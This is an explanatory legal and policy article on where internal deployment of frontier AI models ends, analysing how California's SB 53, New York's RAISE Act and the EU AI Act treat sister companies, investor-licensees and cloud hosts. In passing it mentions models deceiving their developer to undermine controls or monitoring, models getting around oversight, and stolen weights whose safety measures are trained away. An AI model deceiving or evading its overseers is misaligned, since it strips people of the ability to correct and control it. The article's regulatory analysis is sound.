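# Affiliate, Investor and Cloud-Host Access to Frontier AI Models: Where Internal Deployment Ends

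## What internal deployment means, and who counts as inside a company

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day. Its developer, the company that trains it, seldom releases it as soon as training ends. Staff test the model first, and many also use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. AI companies and researchers call this internal deployment, which means making a working model available for use only inside the organisation that developed it. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that this arrangement may end when the developer releases the model or may last for the model's whole life.

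OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

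During such a period, insiders have a more capable model than the public can use, often with fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and permissions that no customer would get, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. Internal use also brings none of the user reports, press coverage or independent research that follow a public release, so regulators depend on what the company chooses, or is legally required, to disclose.

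### Why the label matters

Some duties begin only when a developer makes a model available outside the company. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026 version) treats wide release and internal use differently. For each wide release of a frontier model, Meta promises to publish a report on risks, test results and safeguards, whether it keeps the weights or publishes them. (Model weights are the numbers fixed by training that make up the model; anyone with a usable copy can run it.) For internal use, Meta promises regular risk assessments, with a summary to the authorities "as appropriate".

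Kwon and Casper find a similar split in regulation. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a detailed report on a model is due when the company places it on the market, while a high-level safety framework is the main document for internal systems. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give regulators no means of enforcement against a system that stays inside the company.

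California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on frontier AI, require developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on it every three months or on another reasonable schedule, as Delaney and colleagues explain. Whether a use counts as internal still matters under these laws, because both use "deploy" to mean making a model available to a third party, and some of their duties apply only once that happens. In EU law, a "deployer" is anyone that uses an AI system professionally under its own authority, so a company may be a deployer under EU law without having deployed anything under Californian law.

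To apply any of these rules, someone must be able to tell what is inside a company from what is outside it. This is easy for a start-up that consists of one company and owns its computers, but harder for the largest developers. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models, Anthropic runs its models on the computers of cloud companies that also own part of it, and xAI is part of SpaceX.

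### Groups, investors, licensees and hosts

A legal entity is a company or other body that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A large business usually consists of many legal entities. A parent company controls one or more other companies, called subsidiaries, and subsidiaries of the same parent are sister companies. A company's affiliates are those that control it, those it controls, and those that share a parent with it.

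Control is the power to direct a company's decisions, most clearly through more than half of the votes or the right to appoint most of the board. Influence is weaker. A minority investor, with less than half of the shares, may have a board seat or a veto over a sale of the company and still lose every ordinary vote. Under international accounting standards, an investor with at least 20 percent of the votes is presumed to have "significant influence", but this does not usually make the investor an affiliate. Even without a majority, a shareholder with 40 percent can control a company in practice if thousands of small holders own the rest and few of them vote.

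Licensees and hosts don't need to own shares. A licensee has a contract that permits it to use the model. The contract may cover only requests sent through the developer's interface, or it may include a copy of the weights and the right to modify them. A host is a cloud company whose computers the developer uses to store or run the model.

Four imaginary companies put these relations together:

- A trains a frontier model and has not yet released it.
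- B is A's sister company. Its engineers already use the model to write software for B's own products.
- C owns 25 percent of A and holds a licence to build the model into its services. Its engineers have begun testing an early version.
- D, a cloud company, stores the weights in its data centres and runs the model there when the others send requests. Its contract forbids its own staff to use the model.

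No member of the public can use the model. Whether its deployment is still internal depends on the definition.

### What the definitions in use imply for outsiders

The most widely quoted definition comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or usage "exclusively for the developing organization". Read literally, this excludes any system that an outsider can access. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, so OpenAI's own use of the model in those weeks would not have counted as internal deployment. The primer's list of possible users is broader than this definition. It includes the whole company, select teams and the leadership, but also contractors, government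 partners and outsiders with early access.

Kwon and Casper keep the exclusivity requirement and add that the system must be functioning and performing tasks. An unfinished model that D only stores for A would therefore be in development, and nobody would have deployed it.

*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) proposes a looser boundary that fits testing by outsiders better. As Pistillo quotes it, internal systems are accessible only to company employees "and perhaps to a few external experts given access by the company". The terms "a few" and "experts" are hard to apply because the definition doesn't specify a number of people or a purpose for their access. It covers one evaluator with a login and presumably excludes a partner company with two hundred engineers. The cybersecurity partners who received Mythos Preview fall somewhere between these cases.

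Meta sorts deployment into five kinds. Internal deployment covers models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". A "limited" deployment gives a final version to vetted outsiders, and a "controlled" one goes to a small percentage of product users. The other two are wide releases, one closed and one open. This is the most detailed of the four schemes, but the framework does not define "personnel", so it is unclear whether contractors and the staff of subsidiaries count. C's engineers would fit neither the internal nor the limited category, because they are not personnel and are testing an early version.

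Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) replaced "organization" with "provider". Pistillo, who co-wrote the Apollo primer, later did the same, writing of use "within the provider itself". "Provider" is a term from the EU's AI Act, whose definition begins with "a natural or legal person". That wording suggests a single company, although the definition also includes any "other body".

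| Definition | Who may use an internal model | B, sister company | C, investor with a licence | D, host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | The developing organisation, exclusively | Inside only if "organisation" means the group | Outside | Unclear: D holds the weights but does not use the model |
| Acharya and Delaney | Employees, perhaps a few external experts | Inside only if "company" means the group | Outside, except perhaps a few testers | Unclear, for the same reason |
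| Meta | The company's personnel | Depends on whether a sister company's staff are "personnel" | Outside | Outside if running the model makes it "available" to D |
| Pistillo | The provider itself | Probably outside, if the provider is one legal person | Outside | Unclear |

None of the four specifies whether the organisation is a legal entity or a corporate group. The distinction hardly mattered for the questions they were written to address, which were mostly about the dangers of AI systems that do AI research, but the answer for B depends entirely on it.

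### Four possible tests

Four tests could determine whether a deployment is internal: whether the user belongs to the same legal entity as the developer, whether the user's company and the developer are under common control, who uses the model and for what, and who holds the model's weights. A law could use different tests for different duties.

Under the **same legal entity** test, only company A is inside, and B, C and D are all outsiders. The test is easy to apply because company registers show where one company stops and the next begins. It would also suit the approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a statute makes release less important as a trigger, but it still has to identify the company that bears the duty.

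A strict reading can give odd results. It puts many contractors outside the company because they work for a separate staffing firm, although Delaney and colleagues count contractors with privileged access, like employees, among the insiders who might misuse or steal a model. A merger can also change who counts as inside. If the parent merges B into A, B's engineers become insiders even though they use the model the same way as before.

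Under **common control**, the whole corporate group counts as inside. B is therefore inside, while C and D are outside unless C's stake grows into control or D turns out to be another subsidiary. A good reason for drawing the line here is that a parent can order A to serve B and can move staff and computers between them, so the boundary between the two sister companies may mean little in practice. The drawback is that a group may employ more than a hundred thousand people, and all of them could use an unreleased model without it leaving "the organisation".

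C shows the opposite weakness. Its 25 percent stake does not give it control of A, yet its licence may give it more use of the model than B has. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposes an approach to frontier model access that does not depend on control. Drawing on earlier recommendations about the spyware trade, it would treat subsidiaries, resellers and investors together as the unit of regulation. This would cover C as part of a network to watch, but would not make it part of the developer.

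In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define internal deployment by what a lab uses a model for, rather than by whether only the lab can use it. A model is internally deployed if the lab uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. They argue that the public has the same interest in how much autonomy a model has inside the lab, and in the controls on it, whether or not the model is also on sale. They prefer to call a model that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can access an "unreleased model". Such models have dangers of their own. For instance, outsiders can hardly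 judge what a thief could do with one.

Delaney and colleagues apply the term "internal use" to unreleased models, and to released models that the developer runs internally with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or reduced safety filters.

B's present work would not be privileged, because it shapes B's products and not A's research. It probably would be if B's engineers began generating training data for A. C's case is harder if C also trains models and uses A's model to speed up that research. The task is then of the privileged kind, but it is unclear whether the internal deployment is A's or C's. Purpose is also difficult to check from outside, because company registers don't record it and a regulator would need usage logs or the company's word.

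Holding a model's weights can create risks even if the holder never uses the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that possessing a powerful model creates risks for the public because thieves have a reason to steal it, and testing before release does little to prevent theft. A thief with the weights can train the safety measures away and run the model outside the developer's control.

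Under this test, B is not an outside holder as long as it sends requests without receiving a copy. C's position depends on its licence. D is outside A by every corporate measure but has the weights on its machines, so a strict test would mean that a developer that rents its computers has no internal deployment, and hardly anyone uses the term that way. A milder version would count only those who hold a usable copy. If A encrypts the weights and keeps the keys, D has only unreadable files. But the weights must become readable somewhere for the model to run, so whether D holds a usable copy depends on technical safeguards as well as the contract.

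The two state laws mostly do not regulate D. They place obligations only on model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors.

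## California and New York: when an affiliate is a "third party"

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature first passed a rather different bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They replaced the original text with one modelled closely on California's, so most arguments about one law also apply to the other.

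In both laws, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, shows how the duties depend on size:

- Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before it deploys a new model, or at the same time. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.
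- A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Where the laws use "affiliate" and "third party"

Both laws define "affiliate" but use the word only in the revenue test. (The legislation archive AGORA reproduces California's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).) Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich group from escaping the stricter duties by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue. If company A, the developer in the earlier example, earned $20 million last year and its sister company B earned $3 billion, A is a large frontier developer. The revenue of C, which owns 25 percent of A, doesn't count unless C controls A in practice.

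Whether A has deployed its model depends instead on the meaning of "third party". A deploys the model when it gives a third party access to use, modify, or copy it, or to combine it with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. California's twelve codified definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, do not include "third party" or "internal use", and neither do the sixteen in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses the same "third party" wording.

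B's engineers already use A's unreleased model to write software for B's products. If B is a third party, A has deployed the model and should have published a transparency report first. Otherwise, A does not have to publish one yet.

### Arguments that an affiliate is a third party

The laws place their duties on the "person" who trained the model. A and B are separate legal persons, and in ordinary usage anyone other than A is a third party to what A does. The legislatures could easily have written that A deploys a model only when someone outside its group receives it. But they included "together with its affiliates" in the revenue test and left affiliates out of the definition of "deploy", and courts often presume that such a difference is deliberate.

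The other reading also creates a loophole. Suppose A sells the finished model to B, and B offers it to the public. If B is not a third party, the sale is not a deployment. B's offer doesn't clearly trigger the report either, because only a frontier developer has to publish the report and B never trained the model. A court could avoid this result by finding that A had made the model available to the public through B, but treating B as a third party is simpler.

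On this reading, A's report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. As a large frontier developer, A must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

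Competitors and the public would therefore learn from the report that the model exists, perhaps months before A planned to sell it. A would probably not have to report again until it substantially modified the model, because the duty applies to a "new" model or a substantially modified version. Until then, A could give the same model to other affiliates without another report.

### Arguments that an affiliate is not a third party

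Both laws also use "third party" in their testing provisions. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If B were a third party, A could present an assessment by its own sister company as outside scrutiny, which would defeat much of the requirement's purpose. Since courts usually give a term the same meaning throughout a law, this suggests that affiliates are not third parties.

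An earlier draft of SB 53 weakens the point. It would have required developers to disclose whether a third-party assessor was independent, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The drafters evidently thought that some third parties would not be independent. The final law omits this requirement.

The contents of the transparency report also suggest a product launch. For example, the report must include a way for a natural person to contact the developer, which would be of little use to B's engineers. The committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025), says these reports "only report on models that have been released". But the definition of "deploy" doesn't require a public release. It also covers a sale to a single corporate customer, where the report would seem just as odd.

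Commercial contracts often exclude affiliates from "third parties", but they usually do so through an express definition, and neither the California law nor the New York law has one.

The wording of California's SB 53 favours treating B as a third party, though not conclusively. New York's law is less clear because it defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B plan the model together and share its use, they could count as a single person, which would make B part of the developer. SB 53's definitions do not include "person".

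New York's definition doesn't depend on common ownership, so it could treat an investor as part of the developer while leaving out an affiliate. A sister company that only buys access on ordinary terms may not be acting in concert with A. C, the investor, might be if it and A jointly plan a model and the services that will run on it.

### What A owes if B is inside

If B's use is internal, three parts of A's framework matter most. The framework must describe how A:

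- reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties"
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of use, or how far the company relies on the model's output. They also note that a model may move gradually from experiments into everyday work without anyone deciding to use it extensively. The point when a sister company gets access would be a sensible time for a review, but neither law mentions it.

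A must also send the state summaries of its internal-use risk, by default every three months. In California, A can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York it needs the consent of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public records laws. Kwon and Casper add that regulators don't receive the underlying evaluation data and that neither law provides for independent verification.

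This confidentiality makes it more important whether B is a third party. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, A would have had to publish its assessments of internal-use risk, so the public would have learned something about B's use either way. By September, legislators had replaced publication with confidential summaries. The committee attributes this and several other changes to opponents' concerns. The public now gets a report on the model if B is a third party, and otherwise gets only A's general framework.

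The framework may not deal with B at all, because the statute requires the developer to describe its own approach to its own models. The National Law Review, however, calls the framework an "enterprise-level governance document", which suggests that it covers the whole business. The developer must also send summaries of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, but if A assesses only its own staff's use of the model, there may be no assessment of B's use to summarise.

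### Access that may be neither deployment nor internal use

A might argue that B is not a third party, because the two companies belong to one group. It might also argue that B's work is not A's internal use, because B is a separate company making its own products. If both arguments succeeded, B's access would require neither a public report nor a confidential summary.

The laws don't expressly rule this out, because they never define internal use as everything that is not deployment. A court would probably still reject the combination, since it treats the group as one organisation in the first argument and two in the second. Any gap is also unlikely to be intentional, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. But A prepares its own summaries, so it decides the question first, and a regulator might never learn that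 it came up.

The exception for development and evaluation creates a clearer gap. When A lets an outside laboratory test the model, the laboratory is a third party, but A has not deployed the model, and the laboratory's work is not obviously A's internal use either. A's framework must still cover its use of outside assessors and the security of its weights.

The duty to report incidents depends on neither term. A must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", whoever was using the model at the time. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from when A determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If A and B are separate persons, the deadline probably depends on what A knows, so an incident at B may go unreported until B tells A.

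One type of incident occurs when a model uses deception against "the frontier developer" to undermine that developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Read literally, this definition covers a model that deceives B's engineers and escapes B's monitoring only if B is part of the developer.

California's whistleblower rules similarly protect only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer. B's safety staff work for another company, and legislators had removed contractors from the protections, according to the committee's September analysis.

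### The exception for developing and evaluating the model

Access is not deployment if its "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the frontier model. A can therefore use outside testers, contract engineers and rented computers before release without publishing a report each time. Likewise, if staff at A's affiliate B spend most of their time finding faults in the model, A has not deployed it, even if B is a third party.

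B's work falls outside the exception because writing software for B's products neither develops nor evaluates A's model. Using the model to generate training data for A's next model would probably fall outside it too. The laws refer to developing "the" frontier model, which most naturally means the model B received. That reading excludes work on a successor unless the successor is a further-trained version of the same model.

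C's position depends on why it has early access. If A wants C's engineers to report errors, the primary purpose is evaluation. If A wants C to have its services ready on launch day, C is combining the model with other software, and A has deployed it. In practice A probably wants both. The laws don't specify whether A's purpose or C's counts, or how to decide which purpose is primary. The contract and the usage logs would be the obvious evidence. Once C offers customers a service built on the model, the exception no longer applies.

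### Whether hosting is "copying"

D's contract lets it store and run A's model but not use it. A might still deploy the model by giving it to D to copy, because the definition of "deploy" lists "copying" as an alternative to "use". D's machines copy the weights at least each time they load them into memory, and probably also for backups.

The better reading is that ordinary hosting is not deployment. Deployment would require A to make the model available to D *for* copying, which implies that D may copy it for its own purposes, but D copies it only as part of a service to A. The definition of catastrophic risk also lists "storage" separately from "deployment", so the drafters evidently distinguished the two.

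The opposite reading would have odd effects. A could rely on the exception for development during training, but would have to publish a transparency report as soon as its staff began to use the finished model on D's computers for ordinary work. The rules on internal use would then mostly matter to developers with their own data centres, a limit that nothing in either law suggests.

California legislators had dealt with hosts separately in the vetoed SB 1047. The Assembly committee's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes duties for anyone operating a large computing cluster. Before a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut the training down.

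The answer changes if D's contract allows it not only to host the model but also to sell access to it under D's own name or build it into D's own software. In either case, A has made the model available for use or combination. D's customers are also third parties.

### When a licensee that retrains the model becomes a developer

C's licence might include a copy of the weights and the right to train them further. Suppose A used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model and C adds 10^24, one hundredth of the legal threshold. The result is still a frontier model, because both laws count the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

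Whether C is now a frontier developer is less clear. The definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. C itself has used far too little, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer. It would become one by using more than 10^26 operations on the retraining.

A's original run probably does not count towards C's total, although the definition of a frontier model includes that run and could be read to support counting it. On that reading, any business that made a small adjustment to a frontier model would be a frontier developer, however little it spent. The wording about later training also refers to modifications that "the developer applies", which best fits a company building on its own earlier work.

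The natural reading also has a drawback. C owes no transparency report when it sells its modified version, and A did not make the modifications. A should have published a report when it gave C the weights, but that report describes the model before C changed it.

SB 1047 had a separate threshold for this situation. Under the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a company became a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. C would have needed thirty times as much computing power as in the example to reach the compute threshold.

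Affiliates could also divide the training. If A used 0.8 × 10^26 operations and B continued with another 0.8 × 10^26, the finished model would exceed the threshold, although neither company had reached it alone. In New York, the two could count as one person if they acted in concert. In California, the state would have to show that one of them intended to use the full amount, or that the computing power one used should count as the other's.

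### New York's register of developers and owners

New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer needs one even if the model never leaves the company, so the requirement doesn't depend on who counts as a third party. Unlike California, New York will have a register of these developers, but Kwon and Casper note that it will not identify the systems they run internally.

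If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone with a beneficial interest of at least 5 percent in the developer, as well as former holders from the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 percent, so C's 25 percent stake would be disclosed only if A were private. A private subsidiary of a publicly traded parent seems to meet both conditions, and the Act doesn't specify which threshold applies.

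The list covers only owners. B doesn't own part of A, so it would not appear, and neither would a licensee or host that owns no shares in A. The regulator could ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office".

A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred. If A sold the model to B, a new filing would be required even though both companies are in the same group. Licensing the model to B would not require one, because A would still own it. Buying a model doesn't make B a frontier developer under the Act, so it is unclear whether B would have to file after the sale if it hadn't trained any models itself.

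Penalties of $1,000 a day apply to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without the required filing. D might count as operating the model on its machines. But only large frontier developers have to file, so D probably isn't liable unless it is one itself.

An affiliate's location can also matter. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If A and its computers were in California and B's engineers used the model from an office in New York, New York could argue that the model was partly operating there. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 has no express territorial limit of this kind.

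### Earlier texts that covered the developer's own use

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "deploy" much more broadly. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the term meant "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to third parties. The bill exempted training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law.

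A would have deployed its model as soon as its own staff used it for ordinary work. Before that, it would have needed a published safety protocol and safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not have deployed a model that posed such a risk. B's status would have mattered much less, because there would have been a deployment whether or not B was a third party. If B was a third party, A would have made the model available to it. If A and B were a group acting in concert, and so one person, that person would have been using the model.

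That version also made a buyer the "large developer" if it received full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and the seller kept none of those rights. The 2026 text dropped this rule, which would have closed the loophole of a sale to B.

SB 1047 covered the developer's own use without relying on a definition of "deploy". The bill required a developer to assess a model and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before making it available for commercial or public use, or using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to" training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The "primary purpose" wording in today's laws is looser than "exclusively" because it leaves room for some ordinary work during a test.

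According to the committee's analysis, the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had structured themselves to purposely and unreasonably limit liability, or if their structure would frustrate penalties or court orders. Neither enacted law includes this requirement. A state that wanted to hold B or the parent responsible for A's violation would have to rely on general company law, under which courts seldom set aside the separation between companies.

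### The four companies under the enacted laws

| Who has access | Has A deployed the model? | Main duties that remain if it has not | Difference in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own staff | No | Framework, confidential summaries, incident reports | A needs a disclosure statement even for internal use |
| B, sister company | Probably in California, if B's separate legal status decides | The same, if B's use counts as internal | B may be part of A if they act in concert |
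| C, investor with a licence | Yes, unless its early access is mainly for evaluation | Incident reports, and the framework's rules on assessors and security | A's filing names C if A is privately held |
| D, host | Probably not | Framework's rules on the security of weights, incident reports | D might "operate" the model, but probably has no duty to file |

### Who could settle the meaning

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public official guidance, court decision or enforcement action on the meaning of "third party" in these laws. California's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, offers a confidential channel for incident reports and internal-use summaries. It quotes the statute and refers readers to the full bill.

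California's agencies have little power to clarify the term by regulation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty does not cover "deploy" or "affiliate", and only the legislature can adopt the department's recommendations. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules about which federal incident-reporting standards may replace the state's.

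The New York office has broader powers. It may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could define "third party" or require developers to list the affiliates, licensees and hosts that have access to each model.

Without such a rule, each developer has to classify its own affiliates, and the attorney general can challenge the result in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a group with billions in revenue, these sums may matter less than keeping an unreleased model secret.

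## The EU AI Act: supply within a group and a company's own use

Most duties under the EU's AI Act depend on whether a company has supplied an AI model or system to someone in the EU, or has started using a system there itself. The two American state laws use a "third party" test instead. The EU Act doesn't mention internal deployment, so whether it covers this has to be worked out from its definitions and exemptions.

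The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act presumes a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

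### Models, systems and the definitions in Article 3

A model is not an AI system on its own, as the European Commission (2025) noted in a consultation paper that quotes the Act. It becomes part of one when someone adds the other components needed to use it, such as an interface. For example, a coding assistant is a system that runs on the weights of a frontier model, and the weights alone count as a model.

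Five definitions in Article 3 decide most of the questions about internal use:

- A provider (Article 3(3)) is a person or body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark.
- A deployer (Article 3(4)) is a person or body that uses a system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.
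- Placing on the market (Article 3(9)) means making a model or system available on the EU market for the first time.
- Making available on the market (Article 3(10)) means supplying a model or system for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
- Putting into service (Article 3(11)) means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union".

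Only the last definition mentions own use, and it covers systems but not models. A company that builds a coding assistant for its staff in Paris therefore seems to put a system into service, even if it never sells the assistant. For the model inside the assistant, the only test under the Act is whether the company has placed it on the market.

Article 2(1) uses the same distinction to set the Act's scope. Point (a) covers providers that place models or systems on the EU market or put systems into service there, wherever the providers are based. Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the EU. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

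### A company's own use of a system

Pistillo finds four ways these provisions could cover an internal system. The most direct is the reference to own use in Article 3(11). Article 2 has no general exception for internal use, and the definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish users inside the company from those outside it.

Points (b) and (c) of Article 2(1) provide two more grounds for applying the Act to internal use. Under point (b), a developer whose staff use its system in the EU could be a deployer, because the definition of deployer does not limit the kind of use. Point (c) concerns output used in the EU, which would include results from a research system run in the United States if the developer's staff in the EU use them.

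The fourth argument treats a company's own use as placing on the market. Pistillo bases it on a broad reading of "commercial activity". The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), its handbook on EU product law, describes the term as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. Pistillo has doubts about this argument because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that and "putting into service".

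The Blue Guide also counts against it. According to the same section, making a product available presupposes an offer or agreement between at least two persons, and a company can't make an agreement with itself. The guide mentions own use separately, as something some product laws treat as equivalent to placing on the market. The AI Act expressly does this for systems but not for models.

There is therefore a good argument, based mainly on Article 3(11), that the Act covers internal systems. But that coverage may not require much of a frontier developer. A coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so the main duties would be to avoid the practices the Act bans and to support staff's AI literacy. A system that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but the 2026 amendments postponed most of the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. The more demanding duties for frontier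 developers apply to the model rather than to the systems built on it.

### A company's own use of a model

Recital 97 is the main text on internal models. Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals can't create or override rules.

Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service, the model should also count as placed on the market. Pistillo's main argument for covering internal models relies on this recital. To do useful work inside a company, a model usually needs an interface, computing power and permission to act on other software, which make it part of a system. Once the company puts that system into service for its own use, the duties for models apply along with those for systems. Only a model not yet built into such a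 system would remain outside the Act.

Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose that if the Act covered internal systems but left out general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would regulate the less capable technology and exempt the most capable. He acknowledges the possible reply that the Act generally places lighter obligations on providers of general-purpose models anyway.

Under the same recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect the rights of natural persons. Pistillo quotes this exemption in a footnote but leaves it out of his summary of how the provisions fit together. The exemption weakens his conclusion, since a developer could argue that its coding assistant is this kind of process.

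The exemption may not help frontier developers, because the recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer could argue that no obligation is relevant until it has placed the model on the market, because the articles impose the obligations on providers. The Commission could respond that the developer already placed the model on the market by building it into a working system. Both would be relying on the same recital, and no article settles the matter.

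### The Commission's conditions for internal processes

The European Commission's guidelines take a middle position on internal use. Their examples of placing a model on the market, reproduced by the law firm Freshfields, include offering it through an API or a cloud service and copying it onto a customer's own computers. The last example is using the model in a company's internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats both conditions.

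Either condition is enough. This matches Recital 97, which exempts an internal process only if neither applies. Pistillo cites the example to support his broad reading of "placing on the market", but quotes only the reference to internal processes, not the conditions. Read with the conditions, the example shows that the Commission counts only some internal uses as placing on the market.

"Essential" is hard to apply. A model that drafts every reply from a company's customer support staff is probably essential to that service, while one that summarises staff meetings isn't essential to any product. A model that writes product code falls between these cases. Engineers could write the code by hand, but if they now produce nearly all of it with the model, the company might not be able to maintain its products without it.

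AI research is a harder case. If a developer uses a model to generate training data for the next one, the link to a product for third parties depends on that next model, which might never go on sale. The other condition, on people's rights, is easier to apply to some internal uses. A model that ranks job applicants or monitors employees in the EU affects their rights, even if no customer benefits from it.

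The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that disagrees with them may have to challenge the Commission in court.

### The research exemptions

Two exemptions could take internal use outside the Act. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model or system before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo sees no conflict between this exemption and the rest of the Act, because the Act does not cover training and testing and starts to apply when the company puts the resulting system to use.

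It can be hard to tell when testing ends. Pistillo cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which describes giving staff several early versions "for provisional internal use and evaluation". More staff began using the model over time. Their evaluation of it would fall under Article 2(8), but their ordinary work with it might already be the company's own use. California and New York look at the primary purpose of access in such mixed cases, but Article 2(8) has no such test.

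Article 2(6) exempts a model or system that a company specifically developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Unlike the exemption in Article 2(8), this one still applies after the company starts using the system. But Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the system is in service. A frontier model trained for sale would not normally qualify, even if the company's researchers use it first, because research is not its only purpose.

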